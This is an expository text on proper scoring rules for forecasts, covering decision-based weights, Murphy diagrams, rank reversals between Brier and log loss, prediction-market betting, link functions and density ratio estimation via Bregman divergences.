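Many people who consult a forecast must decide whether to act. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she is 3 units worse off without it than with it, and if the day stays dry, she is 2 units worse off with it than without it. When the probability of rain is p, her expected loss is 3p if she leaves the umbrella and 2(1 − p) if she takes it, so she should take it whenever p is above 2/5.

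Her threshold is the cost of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two costs. That sum, 5, measures what is at stake for her. Now take any user with threshold c and set the stakes to 1, so that acting needlessly costs c and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − c. The expected cost of not acting exceeds that of acting by

(1 − c)p − c(1 − p) = p − c.

The user should therefore act when p is above c, and the wrong choice adds |p − c| to their expected loss. But the user sees only the forecast q and acts when q is above c, so they choose wrongly only if c lies between q and p. If the forecast is 0.3 and the true probability is 0.7, Alice, whose threshold is 0.4, leaves her umbrella at home, which adds 5 × |0.7 − 0.4| = 1.5 to her expected loss. The same forecast error does not affect someone with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.8, because they would make the same choice at either probability.

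Adding up these costs over many users, with w(c) as the density of thresholds near c, gives

R(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, over all c between p and q.

This is the earlier formula for the regret, where w(c) was the curvature of the Bayes risk. A proper loss thus adds up the costs of bad decisions over a population of users, and its weight function describes that population. One user with ten dollars at stake adds as much weight as ten users with one dollar each.

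Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that essentially every proper loss for a yes-or-no event has this form. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. For smooth losses, *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof. Because honesty must minimize expected loss, the slopes of the two penalties satisfy ℓ′(0, q)/q = −ℓ′(1, q)/(1 − q), and this shared value is w(q).

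Levinstein describes a bet that corresponds to the constant weight of the Brier loss. A ticket pays $2 if it rains, and its price is a random amount between $0 and $2, with every amount equally likely. Someone who trusts the forecast q buys whenever the price is below 2q. On average, this person does (p − q)² dollars worse than a buyer who knows p, which is the Brier regret.

The representation assumes that a forecast matters only through the decisions people base on it, and that neither the forecast nor those decisions affect the event. A published forecast of a bank run could violate the second assumption.

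### Rank reversals

Suppose the true probability is 0.05, forecaster A says 0.001 and forecaster B says 0.11. A is closer to the truth in absolute difference, but B is much closer in ratio.

| | A says 0.001 | B says 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of the users misled | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Brier weight on those thresholds | 0.098 | 0.120 |
| Log loss weight on those thresholds | 3.96 | 0.85 |
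| Brier regret | 0.0024 | 0.0036 |
| Log regret | 0.148 | 0.023 |

A scores better under the Brier loss, and B scores better under log loss. A's forecast leads a user with a threshold of 0.02, such as someone deciding whether to buy cheap insurance, to do nothing when they should act. B's forecast leads a user with a threshold of 0.08 to act when they should do nothing. Each mistake results in a loss of 0.03. The Brier loss gives the two users equal weight, while log loss gives the first almost four times the weight of the second, and still more to users with thresholds below 0.02.

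More data cannot resolve the difference in rankings, because these are already expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations. Properness guarantees only that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities.

### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

Brier loss and log loss can rank two forecasters differently even when both use their own information perfectly. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Clara says 0.3 on half the days and 0.7 on the others, and it rains on 30% and 70% of them respectively. Dev knows nothing useful on 85% of days and says 0.5. On the remaining 15%, he knows whether it will rain and says 1 or 0. Clara has the lower average Brier loss, 0.2100 against 0.2125, but Dev has the lower average log loss, 0.589 against 0.611.

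The average loss to users at each threshold shows where they differ. The last column adds a forecaster who always says 0.5.

| Threshold | Clara | Dev | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0425 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.0850 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.1700 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.2125 | 0.250 |

The losses are symmetric around a threshold of one half, so a threshold of 0.9 gives the same losses as 0.1. Clara's forecasts are better for users with thresholds between about 0.35 and 0.65, and Dev's are better for everyone else.

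A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average decision loss against the threshold c. Ehm and colleagues named it after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who noticed in 1977 that rankings of forecasters can depend on the score. The average Brier loss is twice the area under a forecaster's curve. The average of any other proper loss is the area under the curve after it is multiplied by w(c), up to terms that depend only on the outcome.

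One forecaster dominates another if her curve is no higher than the other's at every threshold. Since weights are never negative, she then does at least as well under every proper loss. Clara and Dev each dominate the forecaster who always says 0.5, but neither dominates the other. If two forecasters' curves cross, each does better under losses that put enough weight on the thresholds where her curve is lower.

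With real data, a finite number of comparisons is enough to cover every threshold. On each day a user's cost is c, 1 − c or zero, and which of these applies changes only when c passes that day's forecast. The average cost therefore follows a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so forecasters need to be compared only at the two ends of each line. Sampling error is harder to deal with. Ehm and colleagues compare two methods of forecasting wind speed at an American wind farm, drawing a 95% confidence band around the difference at each threshold separately. Such bands do not give 95% confidence about all thresholds together, so a difference curve that lies below zero throughout is weaker evidence of dominance than it looks.

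One can sometimes establish dominance without data. If one forecast always lies between its rival and the best forecast available from the same information, it misleads only users whom its rival also misleads. Ehm and colleagues give the example of a quantity whose average varies from day to day, symmetrically around zero. One forecaster ignores the evidence and always forecasts 0. Another gets the sign wrong, forecasting −2 when the average is 2. The first dominates the second because 0 always lies between the second's forecast and that day's average.

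The diagrams also work for forecasts of amounts. For example, an investor who can pay θ for an uncertain return has threshold θ and invests if the forecast return is higher. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to expected shortfall, which banks use to measure the average size of their worst losses.

### When all losses agree

Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, asks when the choice of loss does not affect how forecasts rank. He studies forecasts x of the mean of a quantity y, such as next year's inflation, under losses of the form D(y‖x), which include squared error. In the special case where y is 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a yes-or-no event.

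He proves that all such losses give the same ranking under three conditions:

- One forecaster has all the other's information and some useful information besides.
- Any models they use have the correct form.
- The models contain no estimation error.

The last two conditions make each forecast the true mean of y given what the forecaster knows. In the expected value of D(y‖x), the gradient term then averages to zero, which leaves

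E D(y‖x) = E φ(y) − E φ(x).

The first term is the same for both forecasters, so the one with the larger E φ(x) has the better expected score. The less informed forecast is the average of the better informed one over what the less informed forecaster does not know. Averaging cannot raise the expected value of a convex function, so the better informed forecaster does at least as well whichever φ we choose.

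Clara and Dev meet the last two conditions but not the first, since each knows something the other does not. In Patton's example of this, two independent influences act on an economic quantity. One raises or lowers it by 1 with equal probability. The other is a crisis, which has a 5% chance of happening and lowers it by 5. One forecaster sees only the first influence and the other sees only the crisis. With random noise of variance 1, their mean squared errors are 2.19 and 2.00, so the crisis forecaster scores better. Patton then varies the loss using the generator φ(x) = 2e^(ax)/a², whose second derivative is 2e^(ax). A negative a puts more weight on low thresholds, where warning of a crisis is most useful, and the crisis forecaster still scores better. The other forecaster scores better once a is above about 0.12.

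The ranking can also change when either of the other two conditions fails. In one simulation, Patton generated 10,000 observations of a series resembling US inflation or bond yields, in which each value depends on the previous five. He compared a model of the correct form, with coefficients estimated from the latest 100 observations, with the crude rule that the next value will equal the last. The crude rule had the lower squared error, but the estimated model did better when a was above about 0.5 or below about −0.5.

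Patton found similar reversals in 136 quarterly forecasts of US inflation made between 1982 and 2016. The median professional forecast was slightly more accurate than the median consumer forecast under squared error, but less accurate when a was above about 0.5. The ranking of two individual professionals also reversed as he varied the loss, while another pair kept the same order. These year-ahead forecasts overlap and cover a single period of economic history, so they are weak evidence about which group is more skilled. Still, an analyst could report either group as the winner without using an improper loss.

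Patton concludes that whoever commissions forecasts should announce the exact loss in advance, not just ask for the mean. The loss affects what a forecaster with an imperfect model should do. Suppose y equals x² plus noise, where x is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, but the forecaster can fit only a straight line. Under squared error, the best line is 2x. With a = −0.5, it is 0.75 + x, which fits better where x is low. With a = 0.25, it is −3 + 4x, which fits better where x is high.

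### Grounds for choosing a loss

If the users are known, it makes sense to match the weights to their thresholds and stakes. A good score then means good decisions, which are usually the purpose of the forecasts. But it is hard to find out who the users are. Levinstein considers the probability that his house will burn down. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters to him because it affects how much he would pay for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million does not affect anything he is likely to do. Log loss suits the first comparison but gives the second far too much weight. Its total weight is infinite, so it cannot describe any finite population with limited stakes. However, if nobody has a threshold in some range, a perfectly matched loss has no weight there and so is not strictly proper.

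The Brier loss requires no knowledge of users. It treats an error of 0.05 the same way everywhere between 0 and 1, and up to scale it is the only strictly proper loss for yes-or-no events that does so. This seems fair when forecasts serve many unknown purposes, but it means that calling a rare event impossible adds very little expected loss. A forecaster who says 0 when the true probability is one in a thousand has a Brier regret of one in a million, even if the event is a dam failure and thousands of people live downstream.

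One may instead want a score that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose two forecasters each gave 0.5 to the winner of a three-horse race. The first gave the two losing horses 0.25 each, and the second gave them 0.5 and 0. Their losses are 0.375 and 0.5 under Brier's original score, but both are 0.693 under log loss.

With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only smooth strictly proper loss with this property, up to scale and added constants. If the penalty is g(q_y), the honest forecast q = p minimizes the expected penalty Σ pⱼ g(qⱼ) among forecasts that sum to 1 only if pⱼ g′(pⱼ) is the same for every outcome j. As in the earlier argument about f-divergences, having at least three outcomes then means that t g′(t) must be constant, so g(t) is a negative multiple of ln t plus a constant. For a yes-or-no event, requiring this property doesn't rule out any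 losses, because the probability of one outcome determines that of the other.

Log loss also has a direct statistical meaning, since it penalizes an error according to how quickly data would reveal it. Minimizing log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models. Winkler argued that only a logarithmic payoff can both keep forecasters honest and evaluate them. This argument is persuasive if evaluation means asking whose probabilities the data support, but less so for users like Alice, who can measure a forecaster's value by the losses from their own decisions.

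The usual objection to log loss is that it is too severe. If the event in the example of A and B happens, A, who said 0.001, has a log loss of 6.91 and B has 2.21, whereas their Brier losses are 0.998 and 0.792. A forecast of exactly 0 would have an infinite log loss, and no later success could make up for it. A bounded loss such as the Brier loss stops a typing error or a wrongly recorded outcome from deciding a tournament, but it also penalizes false certainty only lightly. If a forecaster rounds every 1% chance down to 0, her Brier regret is only 0.0001 per forecast, yet her forecasts give users no warning of unlikely disasters.

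For forecasts of amounts, severity also affects how a loss penalizes forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares forecasts whose spread is too large or too small by the same factor. Suppose the true distribution is normal with standard deviation 1.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Log regret | Continuous ranked probability regret |
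|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.046 |
| 1.5 | 0.128 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.092 |

Log loss usually ranks a forecast with twice the true spread above one with half the true spread, but this depends on the family of distributions and does not hold for the inverse gamma family, for example. The continuous ranked probability score favours the narrow forecast for distributions of any shape, because its regret is measured in the units of the outcome and stays the same when forecast and truth are swapped. If the truth has spread 1 and the wide forecast has spread 2, changing the units so that all values halve gives a truth of spread ½ and a forecast of spread 1, with half the regret. By symmetry, this is also the regret of the narrow forecast, which has spread ½ when the truth has spread 1. The quadratic loss for densities favours the wide forecast, and the spherical loss treats the two equally.

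These preferences depend on which errors count as equal. Buchweitz and colleagues match errors by ratio. If we match them by difference instead, comparing standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, the continuous ranked probability score favours the wider forecast too. This score therefore does not always reward overconfidence.

The effect appears in practice. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths under log loss and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A combined forecast came first under both, but one team rose from sixth under log loss to second under CRPS, while another fell from fourth to eighth. The teams with unusually wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under CRPS. A retail sales competition showed the same pattern.

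### Scores and market profit

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price acts as a probability. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster who beats the price makes money if she sizes her bets correctly, but that a better forecaster does not always make more.

Let r be the vector of market prices, with one contract for each outcome, and let φ be the generator of the chosen loss. Gu and colleagues have the forecaster buy ∇φ(q) − ∇φ(r) contracts, where a negative number means selling. If she can trade at the quoted prices, her expected profit is

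⟨p − r, ∇φ(q) − ∇φ(r)⟩ = [L(p, r) − L(p, q)] + D(r‖q).

This is the three-point identity rearranged. The term in brackets is her advantage over the market in expected loss. The divergence D(r‖q) measures how far she disagrees with the market and is never negative. So if her expected loss is lower than the market's, her expected profit is positive, provided that her own purchases do not move the price too far against her.

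The bets have to match the loss. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are (0.05, 0.10, 0.85), the forecast is (0.61, 0.39, 0) and the prices are (0.10, 0.89, 0.01). Both the forecast and the prices are poor, but the forecast has the lower expected Brier loss. The forecast differs most from the prices on the first outcome, but a forecaster who buys only that contract pays 0.10 for something worth 0.05 on average. The bets recommended for the Brier loss also sell the second contract, which is priced at 0.89 but worth 0.10 on average, and their total expected profit is 0.72.

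A forecaster can also profit while being less accurate than the market. Suppose an event has probability 0.6 and its contract costs 0.5. Under the Brier loss for a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who says 0.9 buys 0.8 contracts and has an expected profit of 0.08. One who correctly says 0.6 buys 0.2 contracts and has an expected profit of 0.02. Both have an expected return of 20% on each dollar, but the overconfident forecaster makes four times as much because she bets four times as much. If the market price is exactly right, however, a forecaster's disadvantage in expected loss cancels the divergence, and her expected profit is zero however much she disagrees with the market.

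Profit and accuracy can coincide in a market run by an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a formula and raises them as people buy. If the formula matches the loss, the extra cost of moving the price from r to q is D(r‖q), and the expected profit after that cost equals the advantage of q over r in expected loss. Large exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, so profit and accuracy need not coincide there.

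Gu and colleagues tested their bets on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, using past prices from Kalshi and Polymarket and assuming that the bets would not have moved those prices. The table shows results under Brier betting for five of the stronger forecasters, as percentages of the money spent. Letters mark different prompts for the same model.

| Model | Accuracy relative to market | Disagreement with market | Return (95% interval) |
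|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 (27.4 to 50.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 (16.7 to 42.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 (14.4 to 41.4) |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 (2.3 to 33.3) |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 (−3.3 to 17.3) |

Claude had the largest accuracy term but not the highest return, and one version of GPT-5.5 made money despite scoring worse than the market. The models did not all forecast the same events, so some of the differences may reflect question difficulty. A cleaner comparison used four artificial forecasters that covered the same markets and had the same average Brier score, which was better than the market's. They differed only in how their disagreements with the market were distributed, and their returns ranged from 37.7% to 48.8%.

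Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, also let a model trade on Kalshi with real money for 26 days. After fees, its $200 grew to $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few trades produced much of the gain. The trial showed that the method can operate with real fees and limited liquidity, but it was too short to show that the profits would last.

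## Forecasts stated as odds or log-odds

A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 could equally state odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, or log-odds of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. A probability q corresponds to odds of q/(1 − q) and log-odds of ln(q/(1 − q)). Odds run from 0 to infinity, and log-odds can take any real value. Changing the scale doesn't affect a forecast's regret, but it changes the shape of the loss as a function of the number stated, which matters to anyone who fits a forecasting model by minimizing a loss.

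### Duality and the swapped arguments

Let φ be differentiable and strictly convex. Its convex conjugate is

φ*(θ) = the largest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ − φ(x) over all x.

For each x the expression is affine in θ, and the largest of several affine functions is convex, so φ* is convex. The maximum occurs where the slope of φ equals θ. So if θ = ∇φ(x), then

φ(x) + φ*(θ) = ⟨θ, x⟩.

The slope of φ* at θ is the maximizing x, so ∇φ* undoes ∇φ.

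Now let α = ∇φ(p) and β = ∇φ(q). Substituting φ(q) = ⟨β, q⟩ − φ*(β) into the definition of the divergence gives

D_φ(p‖q) = φ(p) + φ*(β) − ⟨β, p⟩.

Replacing φ(p) by ⟨α, p⟩ − φ*(α), and remembering that p = ∇φ*(α), we get

D_φ(p‖q) = φ*(β) − φ*(α) − ⟨β − α, ∇φ*(α)⟩ = D_φ*(∇φ(q)‖∇φ(p)).

The arguments have changed places, so the tangent plane touches the graph at the truth on the new scale, rather than at the forecast as it did on the original scale. For φ(x) = x²/2, which is its own conjugate and has slope x, duality means only that the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

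For log loss, φ is negative entropy and its slope is the log-odds θ = ln(q/(1 − q)). The maximizing probability is e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which gives

φ*(θ) = ln(1 + e^θ).

A true probability of 0.7 has log-odds 0.847, and a forecast of 0.4 has log-odds −0.405. At the true log-odds, the conjugate has height 1.204 and slope 0.7, so its tangent line has height 1.204 − 0.7 × 1.253 = 0.327 at the forecast log-odds. The conjugate itself has height 0.511 there, and the gap of 0.184 equals the log regret found before.

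With m outcomes, a forecaster can leave out the last probability and state the m − 1 logarithms θⱼ = ln(qⱼ/qₘ). The conjugate is then ln(1 + Σ e^θⱼ).

### Link functions

A link function ψ is a continuous, invertible map from probabilities to another scale. The forecaster states v = ψ(q), and the scorer converts v back to a probability before applying the loss. Reid and Williamson call the result, ℓ(y, ψ⁻¹(v)), a composite loss. Its regret is D(p‖ψ⁻¹(v)), so the link doesn't affect which forecast is best or how much a bad one adds to the expected loss.

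For a yes-or-no event, every smooth, strictly proper loss has a matched link, ψ = φ′ with φ = −H. The expected loss is the regret plus H(p), so the middle formula of the duality proof gives

L(p, q) = φ*(θ) − pθ.

Setting p to 1 or 0 gives the penalty for a particular outcome, φ*(θ) − yθ. For log loss this is ln(1 + e^θ) − yθ. The penalty is convex in θ because φ* is, and since the slope of φ* at θ is q, the slope of the penalty is

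q − y.

Reid and Williamson credit Buja and colleagues with the general result that a proper loss is always convex on its matched scale.

The Brier loss behaves differently when the forecast is in log-odds. By the chain rule, the slope of the expected loss with respect to v is (q − p)w(q)/ψ′(q). The logistic link ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)) has slope 1/(q(1 − q)), so the Brier slope is

2q(1 − q)(q − p).

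If the day is dry, p is 0 and the slope is 2q²(1 − q), which rises until q = ⅔ and then falls. The loss is therefore not convex above ⅔ on dry days or, by symmetry, below ⅓ on rainy days. Every non-constant bounded loss has this problem, because a convex function on the whole real line is either constant or unbounded. Reid and Williamson also show that convex proper losses are not robust to noise that flips some of the recorded outcomes.

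### What convexity does for model fitting

Many forecasting models compute the log-odds as a weighted sum of measurements, because such a sum, unlike a probability, can take any real value. Log loss is convex in the log-odds, so it is also convex in the weights, and so is its total over any set of data. A fitting algorithm that keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the global one.

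Take a model with one measurement x and one weight a, in which the log-odds of rain are ax. Suppose x was 10 on a day when it rained and 1 on a day when it didn't. With G(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns log-odds into a probability, the total Brier loss is

(1 − G(10a))² + G(a)².

The total has a minimum of about 0.32 near a = 0.2. An algorithm that moves downhill from a = −1, where the total is 1.07, misses this minimum because the total rises to 1.13 in between. It instead moves towards minus infinity, and the total approaches 1. The total log loss for the same two days has a single minimum near a = 0.28 and decreases towards it from every starting point.

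For any single day and any increasing link, the expected value of a proper loss never rises as the forecast approaches the true probability from either side. Reid and Williamson point out that this property, unlike convexity, may not hold when losses are summed over several days.

Flat stretches of the loss curve slow fitting even when the curve has no hump. If it rains after a forecast with log-odds of −5, which is a probability of 0.0067, the log loss has a slope of −0.993 and the Brier loss a slope of −0.013. An algorithm that takes steps in proportion to the slope therefore hardly corrects the forecast under Brier loss, even though the forecast was badly wrong. The steeper slope of log loss is still an advantage for neural networks, although their total loss is not generally convex in the weights because their log-odds are not a weighted sum of the inputs.

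The Brier loss also has a matched scale, 2q − 1. The loss is convex on that scale, but the scale covers only the numbers from −1 to 1, and a weighted sum can easily fall outside that range.

A link can also make a loss convex. The boosting loss stops being convex in q above ¾, but half of it equals e^(−v) when the event happens and e^v when it does not, where v is half the log-odds. Both are convex in v. Machine-learning programs often start from such a pair of penalties and a score v, without mentioning probabilities. Reid and Williamson show how to recover the probability. If λ₁ and λ₀ are the penalties when the event does and does not happen, the only link that makes the loss proper satisfies

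ψ⁻¹(v) = λ₀′(v) / (λ₀′(v) − λ₁′(v)).

For the exponential penalties, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), so a score of 1 means a probability of 0.88. Someone who mistook the score for ordinary log-odds would report 0.73. The hinge loss of support vector machines, a common type of classifier, has penalties max(1 − v, 0) and max(1 + v, 0). For scores between −1 and 1, the slopes of these penalties are −1 and 1, so the formula converts every score in that range to a probability of ½.

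### The scaled Bregman theorem

Odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x). This conversion divides x by an affine function of itself, and Nock and colleagues have a theorem about divisions of this kind. Let φ be convex and differentiable, let g be differentiable and never zero, and define

φ†(x) = g(x) φ(x/g(x)).

Then

g(x) D_φ(x/g(x)‖y/g(y)) = D_φ†(x‖y)

for all x and y in the domain if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

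- g is affine on the domain.
- φ(z) = ⟨z, ∇φ(z)⟩ at every point z of the form x/g(x).

To prove the affine case, let u = x/g(x) and v = y/g(y), and let T(z) = ⟨c, z⟩ + d be the tangent plane of φ at v. Rescale T in the same way as φ:

A(x) = g(x) T(x/g(x)) = ⟨c, x⟩ + d g(x).

If g is affine, so is A. The gap between φ† and A is

φ†(x) − A(x) = g(x)(φ(u) − T(u)) = g(x) D_φ(u‖v).

The gap and its gradient are both zero at x = y, since T is tangent to φ at v. So the affine function A has the same value and gradient as φ† at y, and is therefore the tangent plane of φ† at y. This means the gap is also D_φ†(x‖y), so the two sides are equal.

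If g is not affine, A differs from its tangent plane at y, which adds d times the distortion of g to the right side of the identity. This extra term is zero for every x and y only if d = φ(v) − ⟨v, ∇φ(v)⟩ is always zero, which is the second condition. The argument does not require φ to be convex.

For odds, take φ(x) = x²/2 and g(x) = 1 + x. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 correspond to odds of 4 and 1. The left side is 5 × ½ × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.225. On the right, φ†(x) = x²/(2(1 + x)). Its value is 1.6 at 4 and 0.25 at 1, and its slope at 1 is 0.375. The distortion is 1.6 − 0.25 − 3 × 0.375 = 0.225.

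The second derivative of φ† is 1/(1 + x)³, so φ† is convex where g is positive, which includes all possible odds. The theorem gives the same result for any convex φ. Where g is positive, the left side is nonnegative, so the distortion of φ† is too, which makes φ† convex on a convex domain.

Below −1, g is negative and φ† is concave. The distortion D_φ†(−2‖0) is −2, because φ†(−2) = −2 and the tangent to φ† at 0 is the horizontal line at height zero. The theorem gives the same value. Dividing each point by its value of g turns −2 and 0 into 2 and 0, whose divergence is 2, and multiplying by g(−2) = −1 gives −2. In the opposite order, the divergence is again 2 but the multiplier is g(0) = 1, so the distortion is +2.

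A distortion like this is not by itself a measure of error, but with x fixed, it equals a known constant, g(x), times an ordinary divergence between the rescaled points. Minimizing the divergence over y therefore means minimizing the distortion if g(x) is positive and maximizing it if g(x) is negative. Multiplying a bound on the divergence by g(x) gives a bound on the distortion, with the inequality reversed when g(x) is negative. Nock and colleagues give an example on a hyperbolic surface where g is negative throughout and the distortion is never positive. Dividing the distortion by g gives a nonnegative measure that grows with the distance between two points, and a standard clustering guarantee then applies to it.

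The second condition covers the spherical loss, with φ(x) = (1 + ‖x‖²)/2 and g(x) = ‖x‖. Every rescaled point z has length 1, so φ(z) and ⟨z, ∇φ(z)⟩ both equal 1 and the condition holds. The theorem gives φ†(x) = ‖x‖, whose divergence is the spherical regret. That regret is therefore ‖p‖ times half the squared distance between p/‖p‖ and q/‖q‖. The constant term ½ in φ doesn't affect its divergence, but the condition would fail without it.

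### From probabilities to density ratios

Suppose a forecaster has a record at an inland station and we want to predict her average Brier loss on the coast, where she has never worked. Pressure is low on 20% of inland days and 50% of coastal days. Her average loss inland is 0.24 when pressure is low and 0.10 otherwise, or 0.128 overall. If her average loss at each pressure level would be the same on the coast, we can weight each inland day by the coastal frequency of its pressure level divided by the inland frequency. The weights are 2.5 for low-pressure days and 0.625 for other days, and the predicted loss is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.10 = 0.17.

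Statisticians call this importance weighting, and the weights are density ratios. With dozens of measurements per day, one can't find the ratios by counting. But one can pool equal numbers of coastal and inland days and train a model to forecast, from the measurements, the probability that a day is coastal. If a and b are the coastal and inland densities of the measurements, Bayes' theorem gives this probability as p = a/(a + b), and its odds are

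p/(1 − p) = a/b.

When the two samples are the same size, the odds equal the density ratio. In the example, a low-pressure day has a 0.714 probability of being coastal, so the odds are 2.5. If the samples differ in size, the density ratio is the odds divided by the ratio of coastal to inland days in the pool.

How good is the estimated ratio if the forecast is good? Let r be the true ratio and s the odds computed from the forecast q. The pooled density is ½(a + b), which equals ½(1 + r)b. The factor 1 + r is g(r) for the affine function in the worked example, so with φ = −H the theorem gives

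average regret = ½ E_b[(1 + r) D_φ(p‖q)] = ½ E_b[D_φ†(r‖s)],

where E_b is the average over inland days. A low average regret therefore means a low average divergence between the true and estimated ratios. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, established this for two distributions, and concluded that essentially any loss for probabilities can serve to estimate ratios. Nock and colleagues extended it to several. Yu, Jin and Ermon (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation*, derive a similar result, and recommend estimating each distribution's ratio to one common reference. Dividing these ratios gives all the others, which are then sure to be consistent with each other.

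### Choosing a loss for large ratios

The loss determines which ratios the model estimates most accurately. Differentiating φ† twice gives the weight on ratios near c:

φ†″(c) = w(c/(1 + c)) / (1 + c)³.

In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, Zellinger (2024) observes that this weight never increases with c under the usual losses, although large ratios are often the ones that matter. Zellinger proposes losses with increasing weights, such as e^(2c). The table compares these losses and includes a popular method that applies squared error directly to the ratio.

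| Loss | Weight at ratio c | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2/(1 + c)³ | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.0015 |
| Log | 1/(c(1 + c)) | 9.09 | 0.50 | 0.0091 |
| Boosting | c^(−3/2) | 31.6 | 1 | 0.032 |
| Squared error of the ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential weight | e^(2c) | 1.22 | 7.39 | 485 million |

These weights apply to absolute errors. Multiplying them by c² gives the weights for small percentage errors, which for log loss are c/(1 + c). This weight rises from 0.09 at a ratio of 0.1 to 0.91 at a ratio of 10, so log loss penalizes a 10% error more heavily when the ratio is large. In importance weighting, however, an error in a day's weight changes the final average in proportion to the error's absolute size, which supports Zellinger's concern.

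Zellinger starts from the desired generator φ for the ratio and works backwards to the loss. The only possible Bayes risk, up to an affine term, is

H(q) = −(1 − q) φ(q/(1 − q)),

and the usual recipe turns H into a loss. If the model's score is f = φ′(s), the loss is also convex in f. Duality shows why. Since D_φ(r‖s) = φ(r) + φ*(f) − rf, and the inland average of rf is the coastal average of f,

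E_b[D_φ(r‖s)] = E_b[φ(r)] − E_a[f] + E_b[φ*(f)].

The first term doesn't depend on the model. One can estimate the other terms from the two samples, without knowing any true ratio, by assigning a loss of −f to each coastal day and φ*(f) to each inland day. For the exponential weight, φ*(f) is ½f(ln(2f) − 1) and the estimated ratio is ½ ln(2f).

In a small simulation, Zellinger used estimated ratios to fit a curve to data from one distribution when the goal was accuracy on another. The squared error on the target distribution was below 0.040 with the exponential weight and above 0.067 with log loss. The exponential weight gave a slightly higher error on the original distribution, 0.798 against 0.778, which is acceptable if only the target matters.

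A larger test used estimated ratios to choose or combine neural networks for a new kind of data, in 484 tasks involving product reviews, motion sensors and images. The exponential weight was among the best methods in 56% of comparisons, against 23% for squared error of the ratio, 17% for boosting and 13% for log loss. The gains in accuracy were mostly small. When networks were combined, average accuracy on product reviews was 78.9% with the exponential weight and 78.1% with the next best loss. On images, it was 52.2% and 52.1%. When a single network was chosen, the exponential weight had a clear lead only on the reviews, of 0.2 percentage points.

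According to Zellinger, it is still an open question how many observations the new losses need. Because the weight is 485 million at a ratio of 10, a few unusual days could dominate the fit. In a trial with ten observations, the exponential weight produced flatter estimates than squared error. Squared error gave extremely large ratios unless Zellinger added a strong penalty for complicated curves.

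## Averaging over uncertainty and over forecasters

A forecaster often has several candidate probabilities and must state one. Tomorrow's chance of rain may turn out to be 0.2 or 0.8, depending on where a weather front stops overnight. Or two colleagues may give different probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.5. The same identity about averages helps in both cases.

### The mean identity

Let X be a random point with mean μ, and write E for the average over X. For any fixed point q,

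E D(X‖q) = E D(X‖μ) + D(μ‖q).

This follows from the three-point identity applied to X, μ and q. The identity's last term, ⟨X − μ, ∇φ(μ) − ∇φ(q)⟩, averages to zero because X − μ averages to zero and the other factor is fixed. For example, if X is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability and q is 0.4, then μ is 0.5. The average squared distance from X to q is 0.10, which is the sum of the average squared distance from X to μ (0.09) and the squared distance from μ to q (0.01).

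The gradient term in D(X‖μ) also averages to zero, so

E D(X‖μ) = E φ(X) − φ(μ),

which is the Jensen gap of X.

None of this requires φ to be convex, but convexity matters when we want the single point q that best summarises X. Only D(μ‖q) depends on q, and if φ is convex, this term is never negative, so no point does better than the mean. If φ is strictly convex, every other point does worse. Without convexity, another point can do better than the mean. For example, if φ(x) = x³ on the whole real line and X is −1 or 3 with equal probability, the average distortion from the mean, 1, is 12, but the average distortion from −2 is −15.

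The mean is best even under lopsided divergences such as relative entropy, where one might expect a cautious forecaster to lean away from zero. Diebold (2014) explains why in a blog post. In one variable, the slope of the average divergence with respect to q is φ″(q)(q − μ). This is zero at q = μ, and the curvature φ″(q) affects only how steep the slope is.

A forecaster who has seen some evidence should likewise report the mean of X given that evidence. Dytso, Fauß and Poor (2020) state this result in *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss*, assuming that X and φ(X) have finite means.

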